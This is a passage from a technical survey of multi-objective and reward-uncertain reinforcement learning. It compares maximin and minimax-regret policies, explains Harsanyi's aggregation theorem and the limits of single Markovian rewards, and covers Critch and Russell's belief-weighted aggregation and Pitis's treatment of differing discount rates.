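The two criteria agree in the running example because both rewards have a maximum of 10, so the regret is always 10 minus the return. If c is 7, dividing reward 2 by 5 makes A worth (10, 0), B (0, 2) and C (7, 1.4). The maximin policy then takes B 74 per cent of the time and C otherwise, and earns about 1.84 under both rewards. The minimax-regret policy takes A 55 per cent of the time and C otherwise, and loses about 1.36 under both. Maximin thus favours reward 2, which now has the smaller numbers, while minimax regret favours reward 1.

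Adding a constant to a reward affects only maximin. If every action earned an extra 20 under reward 1, reward 2 would always be the lower of the two, and the maximin policy would take B every time. Regret would not change, because the best return under reward 1 would rise by 20 too. Maximin therefore requires a meaningful zero for each reward, as well as a common unit.

A different weakness of minimax regret is that it depends on actions the agent never takes. Suppose the rewards are the original ones, with c equal to 7, and the agent gains an action D worth (20, −100). The maximin policy is still C, but the best return under reward 1 is now 20, which raises C's worst regret from 3 to 13. A's regret is 10 under each reward, and no lottery has a lower worst regret, so the minimax-regret policy switches from C to A.

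Rescaling each reward to run from 0 to 1, as Alamdari and colleagues do, makes the criteria agree again because every reward then has the same maximum. But rescaling makes matters worse when D is available. Reward 2 then ranges from −100 to 10 before rescaling, so its differences between A, B and C almost vanish afterwards, and the best policy under either criterion chooses D 29 per cent of the time.

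### Least favourable weights

No single reward function ranks all policies as the maximin score does, but a maximin policy is always optimal for some weighted sum. To see why, note that the lowest of several returns is also their lowest weighted average, which puts all the weight on the lowest one. The attainable set is convex when the agent may randomise, so the minimax theorem of game theory allows us to swap the order of the maximum and the minimum:

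$$\max_\pi \min_i J_i(\pi) = \max_\pi \min_w \sum_i w_i J_i(\pi) = \min_w \max_\pi \sum_i w_i J_i(\pi) = \min_w V(w).$$

The least favourable weights are those at which $V$ is lowest. At those weights, a maximin policy's average return is at most $V$, the best achievable average, and at least the policy's worst return, which equals $V$ by the equation above. The policy therefore earns exactly $V$ on average and is optimal for those weights. Since its average equals its worst return, it earns $V$ under every reward with a positive weight.

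In the running example, when c is 7, $V$ is 7 at every weight from 0.3 to 0.7, so all of those weights are least favourable. When c is 4, the only least favourable weight is 0.5, where $V$ is 5.

Park, Byeon and colleagues (2024), in *The Max-Min Formulation of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, derive this duality for Markov decision processes from linear programming and use it to find the weights. For any fixed weights, ordinary planning computes $V$. Because $V$ is convex, an algorithm that adjusts the weights to reduce $V$ cannot get stuck in a local minimum that isn't the global one. The slope of $V$ with respect to each weight is the return that the best policy for the current weights earns under that reward, so reducing $V$ shifts weight from rewards with high returns to those with low returns.

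The same swap works for regret and gives

$$\min_\pi \max_i \big(J_i^* - J_i(\pi)\big) = \max_w \Big[\sum_i w_i J_i^* - V(w)\Big].$$

The expression in brackets is what an agent with weights $w$ would gain, on average, by learning the true reward before it acts. Minimax regret is the largest such gain over all weights. It is 3 when c is 7 and 5 when c is 4, in each case equal to the most reward worth giving up for an answer at even odds.

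### Why training on those weights can fail

Maximising the weighted sum under the least favourable weights can still produce a policy with a poor worst case. Park and colleagues show this with White's problem, whose three actions are worth (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1) at each step. With a discount factor of 0.9, choosing between the first two by a fair toss at every step earns (15, 15), which is the maximin result. The least favourable weights are equal, and under them the toss scores 15. Always taking the first action also scores 15, but it earns (30, 0). A standard planner may therefore return that policy, whose worst return is 0, even though always taking the third action would earn (10, 10).

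The running example has the same kind of tie when c is 4, so training can end at A alone. When c is 7, the problem disappears because C is the only optimal policy for any weight strictly between 0.3 and 0.7. The problem arises when the maximin policy has to mix policies with different returns. A lottery can be optimal for a weighted sum only if every policy in it is also optimal for that sum, so those policies tie.

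Park and colleagues break the tie with a bonus for randomness. The agent then chooses each action with a probability proportional to $e^{Q/\alpha}$, where $Q$ is the action's weighted value and $\alpha$ is the size of the bonus. In the running example with c equal to 4, it takes A and B with probability

$$\frac{1}{2 + e^{-1/\alpha}}$$

each. That is 42 per cent when $\alpha$ is 1 and 49.8 per cent when $\alpha$ is 0.2, with C making up the rest. If the right odds are uneven, the best weights shift slightly to produce them.

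In one test, an agent controlled the traffic lights at a simulated junction, with a separate reward for short waiting times on each of four roads. The lowest of the four returns was −1,455 with this method and −2,397 for an agent that maximised the average. A third agent, which aimed for a high expected value of the lowest total on each run, reached −1,837. The method put 73 per cent of the weight on the two busier roads. In another test, an agent gathered one object of one type and three of another in a maze. The new method again did best, collecting 0.96 and 2.88 of them on average, compared with 0.76 and 2.56 for averaging. However, a perfect agent would collect all four, so these rewards don't conflict, and the advantage must come from better learning instead of a fairer compromise. (Researchers have also used maximin to train language models for groups with different preferences.)

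### When each reward is known only within a range

People can often give a range for a reward more easily than an exact number. *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (Regan and Boutilier, 2009) studies agents that know only an upper and a lower bound on the reward for each pair of state and action. The possible reward functions then form a box with infinitely many points.

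Maximin is simple in this case, but crude. A policy cannot visit a state a negative number of times, so its worst case is that every reward is at its lower bound. The agent therefore plans for the lower bounds and ignores the upper ones. If one action is worth exactly 5 and another is worth between 4 and 100, it always takes the first and can lose up to 95. The minimax-regret policy takes the second about 99 per cent of the time and loses at most about 1 on average.

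Regan and Boutilier prefer regret for this sort of reason, since it counts against a policy only when another policy would have done better under the same reward. It also gives a guarantee that needs no probabilities. If the minimax regret is $\delta$, no other policy can beat the chosen one by more than $\delta$ under any reward in the box.

Their method finds the policy by building up a list of troublesome rewards:

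1. Use linear programming to find the policy with the smallest worst regret over the rewards on the list.
2. Search the whole box for the reward under which this policy has the most regret.
3. If that regret is no larger than the figure from step 1, stop. Otherwise add the reward to the list and start again.

In the running example with c = 4, step 1 gives A when only reward 1 is on the list, and step 2 finds that A loses 10 under reward 2. When both rewards are on the list, step 1 gives the fair toss, which loses 5, and step 2 finds no reward under which it loses more.

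When the possible rewards form a box, step 2 is the difficult one. A policy's regret is convex in the reward, so it is highest at a corner of the box, and a box for 50 state-action pairs has about $10^{15}$ corners. Oh and Kim (2011) note in *A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs* that computing a minimax-regret policy is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case quickly. Regan and Boutilier's exact search was practical only for small problems. A faster approximation changed the minimax regret by well under 10 per cent on average.

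The problem is much easier when the list of rewards is short. If the agent may randomise, one linear programme solves it, with one constraint for each reward. If the agent can't randomise, the problem can be hard even with two rewards. For example, suppose an agent hands out items of different sizes to two owners, and each reward is the total size that one owner receives. Tossing a coin for each item gives both owners the same expected total. But to find the best deterministic policy, the agent would have to work out whether the items divide into two piles of equal total size, which is an NP-hard problem.

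### Using policies that are best for some reward

Step 2 is easier if the agent already has a list of all the policies that are optimal for some reward in the box. (Researchers call these policies nondominated, although the condition is stricter than Pareto optimality.) The policy that beats the current one by the most must be on this list. For each policy on the list, a linear programme can find the reward under which that policy has the greatest advantage over the current one.

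Oh and Kim's algorithm compiles the list by moving through the space of rewards, where each policy is optimal in a region with flat sides. It starts in one region, finds its sides, crosses each one and records the policy that is optimal there. In the running example with c equal to 7, it could start at equal weights, where C is optimal, then cross the boundary at 0.7 to find A and the one at 0.3 to find B. Its running time grows in proportion to the number of policies on the list, which made it orders of magnitude faster than Regan and Boutilier's procedure.

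The list can be enormous. Regan and Boutilier (2010), in *Robust Policy Computation in Reward-Uncertain MDPs Using Nondominated Policies*, found that a small part of it is enough to approximate minimax regret very closely. In *Robust Online Optimization of Reward-uncertain MDPs*, they add and remove policies as a user answers questions about the rewards.

### Which questions reduce regret

An agent that will never learn its rewards exactly may still be able to ask a few questions about them. Regan and Boutilier's questions have the form "Is this reward at least $b$?", where $b$ is the middle of the reward's current range, so each answer halves that range. To choose which reward to ask about, they multiply the width of its range by how often the current policy, or the policy that beats it by the most, visits that reward's state-action pair. They include the visits because a wide range doesn't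 matter if neither policy ever reaches the pair.

In tests on 20 random problems with 50 unknown rewards each, the agent had a nearly optimal policy after fewer than 50 questions on average, and could prove that its policy was optimal after fewer than 100. It did not need to know the rewards precisely to choose a policy, since the total width of the ranges was still 68 per cent of what it had been at the start. Always asking about the widest range reduced the total to 16 per cent, but the regret fell more slowly.

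In a larger test, an agent divided computing resources between two servers, with 900 state-action pairs. The regret-based method brought regret close to zero after 200 questions, which concerned only 12 per cent of the pairs. The maximin method spread its questions over 68 per cent of the pairs and left more regret. Except during the earliest questions, the regret-based method also achieved better worst-case returns than the maximin method, which is designed to maximise them, because its questions were more informative.

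### Worst cases near a proxy reward

A designer may have a proxy that is roughly right, without being able to list the alternatives. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, treat reward functions as vectors and assume that the true one lies within some angle $\theta$ of the proxy. (They ignore any part of a reward that has no effect on how it ranks policies.) An occupancy measure can then be split into a distance $x$ in the direction of the proxy and a distance $y$ at right angles to it. The worst reward within the angle tilts directly away from the sideways part, so the maximin policy is the one that maximises

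$$x - y\tan\theta.$$

With an angle of 30 degrees, a policy with $x = 10$ and $y = 8$ scores about 5.4, and a policy with $x = 8$ and $y = 2$ scores about 6.8. The agent chooses the second policy, giving up some proxy reward to avoid going far in a direction whose value it doesn't know. An agent that averaged the rewards would choose the first policy if the possible rewards were spread evenly around the proxy, because their errors would cancel.

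Karwowski and colleagues also derive a simpler rule, which stops training once the proxy improves too little for each unit of change in the occupancy measure. They tested it on thousands of small random problems. The true return rose and then fell in 19 per cent of the runs without the rule and never fell with it, but stopping early lost between 10 and 44 per cent of the reward on average, depending on the environment. The rule also gives no protection if the true reward lies outside the assumed angle.

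Demonstrations are another source of candidate rewards, because many reward functions can explain the same behaviour. Zhou and Li (2024), in *Rethinking Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, keep every reward function under which the demonstrator does nearly as well as the best policy, and train a policy to minimise its worst-case regret over that set. One network searches for the reward that gives the current policy the most regret, while a second policy trains on that reward to estimate how much better the agent could do. In maze tasks, the agents learned from fewer attempts than standard imitation methods and did better in mazes that differed from those in the demonstrations. The set must not be too large, since no policy does well under every conceivable reward.

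### What one policy loses and a few more recover

If the true reward becomes known just before the agent acts, a complete coverage set removes all regret. But a hospital may have to validate every treatment protocol, and a rescue team can rehearse only a limited number of plans. In *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies*, Lutz, Vos and colleagues (2026) therefore look for the set of $k$ deterministic policies that minimizes the worst-case regret left after the agent picks the most suitable one.

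Suppose the weight in the running example can be anything from 0 to 1. When c is 7, the best single policy is C, with a worst-case regret of 3. The best pair is A and B, with a worst-case regret of 2 at equal weights, and all three together have zero regret. When c is 4, the best deterministic policy has a worst-case regret of 6, but A and B together have zero regret.

Lutz and colleagues used six kinds of task, most of which involved uncertainty about how the environment works. Only a maintenance task varied the rewards alone. In that task, a machine wears out in stages, and the operator can wait, service it, repair it or replace it. There are 18 possible combinations of repair and replacement costs. The best single policy had a worst-case regret of 555, or a little over half a unit per step at the discount factor of 0.999. For comparison, a failed machine costs 8 units per step.

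The policy that was best for the average costs had a worst regret of 580, about 5 per cent more. In two versions with finer stages of wear, the differences were about 8 and 6 per cent. When only the rewards were uncertain, averaging protected the operator almost as well as minimising the worst regret. Averaging did much worse in some of the other tasks. In a taxi task with uncertain weather and unreliable passengers, its worst regret was 35.4, against 12.5 for the best single policy that Lutz and colleagues found.

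Adding a second policy produced the largest improvement in every task. It removed all regret in a power-management task with six possible environments and in a small grid world with seven possible layouts of holes in the ice. Reaching the goal in that grid world is worth 1, and the best single policy had a worst regret of 1.00, so it earned almost no reward in at least one layout. In the other tasks, the second policy also helped substantially, and each further policy helped less.

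### Caution against averaging

Neither maximin nor minimax regret depends on how likely each reward is. When c is 7, both select C even if reward 1 is 99 per cent likely to be the true one, which gives an average of 7 instead of 9.9.

In *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart*, Armstrong's main objection to maximising the minimum reward is that it ignores known trade-offs. Suppose just one of a trillion trillion variables is necessary for anything to have value, and the agent doesn't know which. An agent that maximises the average reward will risk one of the variables for a large enough benefit, but an agent that maximises the minimum over all the candidate rewards won't risk any of them for any benefit. If one variable has already failed, the second agent will give up almost everything else for even a tiny chance of restoring that variable.

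A single far-fetched candidate reward can have a similar effect in the running example. When c is 7, the maximin policy is C, with a worst return of 7. If we add a third reward that gives 1 for B and nothing for A or C, the maximin policy becomes B ten times out of eleven and A otherwise, and its return under reward 1 falls to 0.91. Minimax regret still chooses C, because the agent can lose at most 1 under the new reward. A far-fetched reward with very large numbers would change the minimax regret policy instead.

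Armstrong thinks good reasons for caution should be built into the average, even when they come from mathematical guarantees. If a theorem limited the losses from maximising the minimum, the designer could use it to identify which losses the average should penalise more heavily. He also suggests that a designer who carefully chose which functions to include in the minimum would end up building in much the same trade-offs as the average. But he allows that, in practice, people may be too clever when they try to write down all their preferences, and a plain minimum might then be safer.

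One reader replied that somebody may have *chosen* the unknown facts to cause harm. For example, a vehicle may have to cross a minefield laid by an opponent with a limited number of mines, some of them duds. If the driver cannot predict where the mines are, the game-theoretic strategy is to choose a route at random, with probabilities calculated against the worst distribution of mines. This looks much more like maximising a minimum than maximising an average.

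By duality, the worst distribution of mines corresponds to the least favourable weights, and an averaging agent that understood its opponent would believe in exactly those weights. But several routes may tie under that belief. Maximin determines the probability of taking each one, while averaging gives no reason to randomise. In the running example with c equal to 4, A is worth 5 on average at even weights, but 0 against an opponent who expects the agent to take A.

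*Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* also argues that dealing with an adversary seems to require randomising. Demski's example is quantilisation, in which the agent picks at random from the top few per cent of a range of ordinary actions instead of always taking the highest-scoring one. The more certain the agent is about its reward, the smaller that top group can safely be. Demski finds quantilisation attractive because it limits how hard the agent optimises, while an agent that averages its rewards always optimises as hard as it can.

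The probabilities may also be unreliable, even without an opponent. A guarantee based on an average is only as good as its weights, whereas a regret bound holds whatever the weights are. But the bound still assumes that the true reward is in the set, and someone has to choose that set. The obvious reason to leave out the far-fetched third reward is that it is unlikely, so a cautious designer still relies on judgements of probability, but only to decide which rewards to include. That choice matters a great deal for regret, whereas adding an unlikely reward with modest stakes barely changes an average.

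A designer can also balance the average return against the worst case. Xu and Mannor note that planning for the worst case may make a policy too conservative. When only the rewards are uncertain, their method computes every efficient compromise between the return under the best estimate of the rewards and the worst-case return. Suppose the best estimate of reward 1's weight is 0.8. A then has an average return of 8 and a worst return of 0. If c is 7, switching to C raises the worst return to 7 and lowers the average by only 1. If c is 4, the fair toss raises the worst return to 5 but lowers the average by 3, while taking A four times out of five and B otherwise gives an average of 6.8 and a worst return of 2.

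## When no fixed weighted sum will do

Maximin and the Tchebycheff score both depart from the weighted sum of rewards, and a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955 shows what is lost by doing so. The theorem is about a society choosing on behalf of people who disagree, but it applies equally to an agent with several principals.

### Harsanyi's aggregation theorem

Harsanyi assumed that each person, and society as a whole, ranks lotteries by their expected utility. Such a ranking obeys several axioms, two of which matter here. Independence means that mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportions, doesn't change which is better. Continuity means that if $p$ is better than $q$ and $q$ is better than $r$, a lottery between $p$ and $r$ still beats $q$ when the chance of $r$ is small enough. The only link between people and society is Pareto indifference: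 if everyone is indifferent between two lotteries, so is society. It follows that society's utility is a weighted sum of the individual utilities, plus a constant:

$$U = b + \sum_i w_i U_i.$$

To see why, suppose c is 5 in the running example. Action C and a fair toss between A and B then both give each of the two owners an expected utility of 5. Both owners are indifferent between C and the toss, so society must be too. Society values the toss at the average of its values for A and B, so it must value C at that average. The same reasoning applies to every lottery, so society's value cannot be a curved function of the two owners' utilities. Society therefore cannot prefer C for being fairer than a toss that leaves one owner with nothing, although many people would.

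Harsanyi's theorem does not determine the weights. They can be negative, because Pareto indifference doesn't require society to prefer what everyone prefers. *Utilitarian Theorems and Equivalence of Utility Theories* (2023) proves that the weights can all be positive exactly when society also prefers any option that Pareto-dominates another. The weights also may not be unique. If two owners have identical utilities, only the total of their weights matters.

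Further axioms can determine the weights. In *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, Peitler and Schlag (2024) require impartiality between people and limit which facts about other options may affect a choice. Two versions of their axioms lead to an equally weighted sum of utilities, with each person's utility rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The rescaling covers only the options now available in one version and every conceivable option in the other.

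The outcomes included in the scale can determine which option wins. In an example from the economist David Pearce, option $x$ gives four children 1,001 toys each and lets a fifth child die. Option $y$ gives the four children 1,000 toys each and cures the fifth. If the scale covers only $x$ and $y$, each child's preferred option scores 1 and the other scores 0, so $x$ wins by four to one. If the scale also includes outcomes in which each of the other children dies, an extra toy is worth only a tiny fraction of it and $y$ wins easily. But the wider scale lets options that nobody will ever take affect the choice, as in Ecoffet and Lehman's "doomsday" example.

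The economist Amartya Sen objected that Harsanyi's theorem has little to do with welfare. Its utilities describe how people choose between lotteries, and a person's caution about gambles need not measure how well off they are. John Weymark added that the sum is linear only because Harsanyi chose to represent preferences by expected utilities, although any increasing function of those utilities would represent the same preferences. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015), in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, reply by imagining an observer who already ranks certain outcomes by adding up people's welfare. If that ranking can be extended to lotteries in a way that meets Harsanyi's conditions, they prove that the welfare measures must themselves be expected-utility functions. Harsanyi's sum is then a weighted sum of welfare, though the weights may be unequal. A critic can still deny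 that such an extension exists. The objection matters less for an agent's reward functions, because each one measures expected return by definition, but it applies again when a designer uses those rewards to represent people's welfare.

Harsanyi's theorem also assumes that everyone can compare every pair of lotteries. Danan, Gajdos and Tallon drop this assumption in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem with Incomplete Preferences* and obtain a set of weighted sums instead of one. Society, like its members, then cannot rank some options.

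### What a single reward can express

A Markovian reward depends only on the current state and action, as every reward function in the standard model does. Skalse and Abate ask which ways of combining several rewards a designer could replace with one such reward. An objective, in their sense, is a rule that ranks all policies by their return vectors. They prove that if any single Markovian reward ranks the policies in the same order, some weighted sum of the original rewards does so too. (Here too the weights may be negative.)

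The reason is much the same as for Harsanyi's theorem. Policies with the same return vector tie under the objective, so they must have the same return under the single reward. That return is therefore a function of the return vector. Choosing between two policies at random averages both their return vectors and their returns under the single reward, so the function must be linear plus a constant. Harsanyi's theorem assumes a finite set of outcomes and considers every lottery over them, while Skalse and Abate's allows infinitely many possible runs but considers only the distributions over runs that some policy can produce.

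They then apply the theorem to four objectives. The table describes each objective for two rewards and gives the special cases where one reward is enough.

| Objective | How it ranks policies | When one reward can express it |
|---|---|---|
| Strict priority | By reward 1, using reward 2 only to break ties | One reward is trivial, or the two are equivalent or exact opposites |
| Maximin | By the lower of the two returns | One reward is never above the other, or the two are equivalent |
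| Counting thresholds | By how many returns reach a set level | Every policy reaches the same thresholds |
| Floor on reward 1 | By reward 1 below the floor, by reward 2 once both policies reach it | No policy reaches the floor, every policy does, or the rewards are equivalent |

Skalse and Abate's statement about maximin omits an exception for equivalent rewards. Suppose that $J_2 = 2J_1 - 5$ for every policy and that $J_1$ runs from 0 to 10. $J_2$ is the lower return when $J_1$ is below 5, and $J_1$ is the lower return when it is above 5. The lower return always rises with $J_1$, so reward 1 alone ranks the policies as maximin does.

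Lotteries between policies show why three of the objectives can't be written as a fixed weighted sum. Under a single reward, a lottery between two policies can't be better than both or worse than both. Under maximin, A and B each score 0, but a fair coin toss between them scores 5. If the threshold is 6 for each reward, A and B each reach one threshold and the toss reaches neither. With a floor of 3 on reward 1 and c equal to 7, the best policy chooses C with probability 3/7 and B otherwise. It earns 3 under reward 1 and about 8.7 under reward 2, and it ranks above both B and C.

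Adding memory to the state doesn't solve this problem. Skalse and Abate offer the intuition that a maximin agent may need to know how much of each reward it has already earned. That is true if the agent cares about the lower total on each run. But their formal objective uses expected returns, and a stationary policy can achieve any vector of expected returns that any other policy can. Even if a single reward depended on the whole history, it would still value a coin toss between two outcomes at the average of their values.

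Strict priority passes the coin-toss test but violates continuity. Rodriguez-Soto, Rodriguez-Aguilar and Lopez-Sanchez, in *An Analytical Study of Utility Functions in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, consider three actions worth (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). Strict priority for reward 1 ranks (1, 1) first, then (1, 0), then (0, 1). A weighted sum that counts reward 1 ten times as much as reward 2 ranks the three actions in the same order. Now take a lottery that yields (1, 1) with probability 0.95 and (0, 1) otherwise. It earns (0.95, 1), so strict priority ranks it below (1, 0), but the weighted sum gives it 10.5 against 10. Counting reward 1 a thousand times as much only moves the problem to lotteries with less than a one in a thousand chance of (0, 1). (Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues' own argument uses lotteries between the first two actions, which the weighted sum in fact ranks correctly.)

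The economist Gerard Debreu showed that no scalarisation of any kind can represent strict priority over a whole region of return vectors. Each level of reward 1 would need its own interval of scores to allow for differences in reward 2, and the number line cannot fit that many separate intervals. One reason to doubt that people have such priorities is that someone who gave safety strict priority over speed would accept any delay to remove a one in a billion chance of a scratch.

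An agent can still pursue objectives that no single reward function can express. Skalse and Abate cite existing algorithms for ranking objectives in strict priority and for keeping objectives above a minimum level. For any smooth scalarisation, they suggest calculating how the score changes with the policy's parameters and adjusting those parameters to raise it.

### Sharing the best policy but not the ranking

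Skalse and Abate prove that no weighted sum ranks all policies in the same order as maximin. This is consistent with every maximin policy being optimal under the least favourable weights, because that duality result concerns only the best policy. The table compares the two scores in the running example when c is 4.

| Policy | Lower return | Weighted sum at equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| Fair toss between A and B | 5 | 5 |
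| C | 4 | 4 |
| A or B alone | 0 | 5 |

The toss has the highest score in both columns. Maximin ranks C far above A, however, and the weighted sum ranks A above C.

The other objectives can also share their best policy with a weighted sum. In a finite problem, a large enough weight on reward 1 makes the strict-priority policy optimal. The best policy for a floor of 3 when c is 7 is optimal at a weight of 0.3 on reward 1, where it ties with B and C. If a designer needs only the right optimum, the limitation almost disappears. Skalse and Abate accept that for any deterministic, stationary policy, some Markovian reward makes it optimal. They want a reward to capture the whole ranking of policies because learning often stops short of the optimum. That reason matters most when the agent ends up far from the optimum or when the weighted sum ties the optimal policy with a much worse one.

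With a nonlinear objective, an agent that reconsiders its plan partway through may also abandon it. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues describe a task whose first step always earns (1, 0), after which the agent chooses between (2, 20) and (3, 1). Suppose the user values a return vector $(x, y)$ at $\sqrt{x^2+1} + y/20$. At the start, the agent plans to choose (3, 1), because the total return (4, 1) is worth about 4.17 and (3, 20) about 4.16. If it reconsiders after the first step and counts only the rewards still to come, it prefers (2, 20), which is worth about 3.24, to (3, 1), which is worth about 3.21.

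| | Choosing (2, 20) | Choosing (3, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Value at the start | 4.16 | 4.17 |
| Value after the first step | 3.24 | 3.21 |

At the start the agent plans to choose (3, 1), but if it applies the same formula to only the remaining rewards after the first step, it switches to (2, 20). No policy, even a stochastic one, is best from both states. This provably cannot happen if the utility is an increasing function of a weighted sum. If the utility is merely continuous, a best policy exists from each state, but it may differ between states. The agent can avoid the reversal by remembering its first reward and continuing to apply the formula to the total.

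### Risk and possibility

A single reward can also fail to express one person's attitude to risk, even with only one kind of good. Suppose a user prefers a certain 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing. In a one-step choice, replacing each reward with its square root captures this preference. Over many steps it doesn't, because the square root of a total is not the sum of the square roots. Skalse and Abate prove that if two Markovian rewards rank all conceivable runs identically and the discount factor is at least 0.5, the totals from one are a rescaled copy of the totals from the other. So no second reward can turn the original totals into a standard risk-averse utility. The proof covers every sequence of states and actions, including those that a particular environment rules out. If each state can be reached by only one path, the state records the past and this limit no longer applies. Keeping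 running totals in the state, as Peng and colleagues do, has a similar effect.

Some instructions, such as "always be able to return to the start", concern what the agent is able to do, rather than what it does. In any one environment, a designer could list the states from which return is possible and write an ordinary reward that penalises leaving them. Skalse and Abate prove that no single reward works in every environment, so the designer would have to know the environment in advance.

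### Principals who disagree about the facts

Harsanyi's theorem assumes that everyone uses the same probabilities. Critch and Russell consider two principals with different beliefs about what their shared agent will observe. In their example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Neither cares about the cake's colour, but Alice is 90 per cent sure that it will be red and Bob is 90 per cent sure that it will be green.

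If the robot splits the cake, each gets 20. If it gives the cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects $0.9 \times 30 = 27$. Before they see the cake, both prefer the second policy, which amounts to a bet on the colour.

A robot that looks at the cake and then maximises a fixed weighted sum cannot carry out this policy. It gives Bob the whole cake if Alice's weight is below one third, gives Alice the whole cake if her weight is above two thirds, and splits the cake in between. The colour makes no difference because neither owner's utility depends on it. At exactly one third, the robot is indifferent between splitting the cake and giving it all to Bob, so it could choose based on the colour, but Alice would still never get more than half.

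The Pareto-optimal rule uses each principal's own beliefs to evaluate what is good for that principal, and it changes their weights as observations arrive. After observations $o_1, \dots, o_t$, principal $i$'s weight is proportional to

$$w_i \, P_i(o_1, \dots, o_t),$$

where $w_i$ is the initial weight and $P_i$ is the probability that principal $i$ gave those observations in advance, taking the agent's actions as given. With equal initial weights, a red cake raises Alice's weight to 0.9, so she gets all of it. If each owner had been only 60 per cent sure of their colour, the weights would move to 0.6 and 0.4, and the robot would split the cake. That is right, because the bet would then be worth only 18 to each of them.

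Small differences in predicted probability add up. If Alice gives each observation a probability of 0.6 and Bob gives it 0.5, her weight rises from 0.5 to 0.86 after ten observations and 0.97 after twenty.

The proof uses the imaginary coin that decides at the start whose problem the agent faces. Each observation is evidence about how the coin landed, so Bayes' rule gives the formula. The agent doesn't have to believe the coin exists. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, suggests that a person who combined several outlooks in this way might feel as if they were discovering the answers to moral questions by observing the world.

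At the start, the policy still maximises a weighted sum, $w_1$ times Alice's expected utility plus $w_2$ times Bob's, with each expectation calculated from that person's own beliefs. The weights have to change only when the agent makes its later decisions one at a time.

### Whether the bet is a good idea

Armstrong's advocates accepted a one-sided rule because neither knew whose reward would have the higher weight. Alice and Bob have a stronger motive to accept one, since each expects to win the bet. But if the cake turns out to be green, Alice gets nothing when she could have had half, and she has good reason to regret the agreement. Critch and Russell note that the agreement works only if the principals are still willing to uphold it after the bet is settled.

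At least one of them is also badly wrong about the colour. Whatever the true chance of red, the bet yields a total of 30 and splitting yields 40. They all approve of the policy only because they disagree about the facts, and someone who knew the true odds could reasonably object to it. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, makes this criticism for cases where the agent has better information than its principals, and concludes that it is worth trying to unify their beliefs first. But the principals have to consent to the policy, and they will judge it by their own beliefs. Critch and Russell want shared control to be attractive enough that companies or countries don't build rival systems instead.

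Economists know the underlying conflict from a 1995 theorem by Philippe Mongin. According to *Belief-Averaged Relative Utilitarianism* (2020), the theorem shows that a society with one set of beliefs and one utility function that respects every unanimous preference must have the same preferences as one of its members, unless everyone shares the same beliefs or the same utilities. The paper restores the weighted sum by requiring society to respect unanimity only in a restricted class of cases. Critch and Russell respect unanimity in full, so their agent cannot behave like someone with one set of beliefs and a fixed utility function.

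Their result also assumes that the principals know each other's beliefs and still disagree after taking them into account. If Bob had already seen the cake, Alice should learn from his confidence instead of betting against him. Critch lists this among several unsolved problems, including that Pareto optimality does not guarantee either principal more than they could get without an agreement.

Principals may also misreport their beliefs. Suppose Alice is only 60 per cent sure the cake is red, Bob is 90 per cent sure it is green, and their initial weights are equal. If Alice is honest, a green cake reduces her weight to 0.31 and she gets none of it, so she expects 18. If she claims to be 50 per cent sure, a green cake reduces her weight only to 0.36 and the robot splits it. She still gets all of a red cake, so she now expects 26, while Bob's expectation falls from 27 to 18.

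### Different discount rates

People who agree on all the facts may still differ in patience. Pitis describes an agent that chooses between work and play at every step. One reward gives 0.5 for play and has a discount factor of 0.5, while the other gives 0.3 for work and has a discount factor of 0.9. The two rewards start with equal weights, and the total value of a plan is the sum of its two returns.

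| Plan | Total value |
|---|---|
| Always play | 1.00 |
| Always work | 3.00 |
| Play once, then always work | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then always work | 3.18 |

The agent plays today and intends to start working tomorrow. But if it replans each day with the original weights, it faces the same table and plays again. It therefore always plays, which is the worst plan in the table.

The preference reverses because the two rewards are discounted at different rates. Playing tomorrow instead of working gains 0.5 under the play reward and loses 0.3 under the work reward. Discounted to today, the gain is 0.25 and the loss is 0.27, so working is better by 0.02. Tomorrow, with the original weights, playing is better by 0.2.

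Pitis proves that no choice of a single Markovian reward avoids this in general. Consider two plans that begin with the same action, and let $\Delta_1$ and $\Delta_2$ be the differences between their returns from the next step onwards. Today, the combined difference is

$$w_1\gamma_1\Delta_1 + w_2\gamma_2\Delta_2.$$

An agent with fixed weights and its own discount factor $\gamma$ would calculate it as

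$$\gamma\,(w_1\Delta_1 + w_2\Delta_2).$$

These agree for all possible differences only if $\gamma_1 = \gamma_2 = \gamma$. The theorem assumes expected-utility preferences, Pareto indifference and dynamic consistency, meaning that today's preferences about tomorrow's actions match tomorrow's preferences. It also requires the method to work for any combination of individual preferences and to give each one some influence.

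The solution is to multiply each weight by its reward's discount factor at every step, so that after $t$ steps the weight on reward $i$ is proportional to $w_i\gamma_i^t$. After one step, the work reward counts 1.8 times as much as the play reward, and the agent keeps to its plan. After five steps, it counts about 19 times as much ($1.8^5$) and has 95 per cent of the weight. An agent that went back to equal weights at that point would undo its own plan.

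The agent only has to remember one extra number for each reward, not its whole history. If the principals differed in their beliefs as well as their patience, then by the same reasoning each weight would be proportional to $w_i\gamma_i^t P_i(o_1, \dots, o_t)$.

Pitis doubts that this rule should be followed for long. Under dynamic consistency, the preferences at the first step determine everything that happens later. That may suit an individual who wants to stop procrastinating, but it is much less attractive if each step is a new generation, because people would have to carry out their ancestors' wishes. Giving every generation some weight doesn't help much, because with infinitely many generations and bounded utilities, a finite number of early ones still decide nearly everything.

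The premise that different discount rates deserve equal respect is also open to question. If there were one correct rate, the agent could apply it to every reward, and a fixed weighted sum would work again. Pitis leaves open whether such a rate exists and how to choose the agent's own discount factor, which the axioms do not determine.

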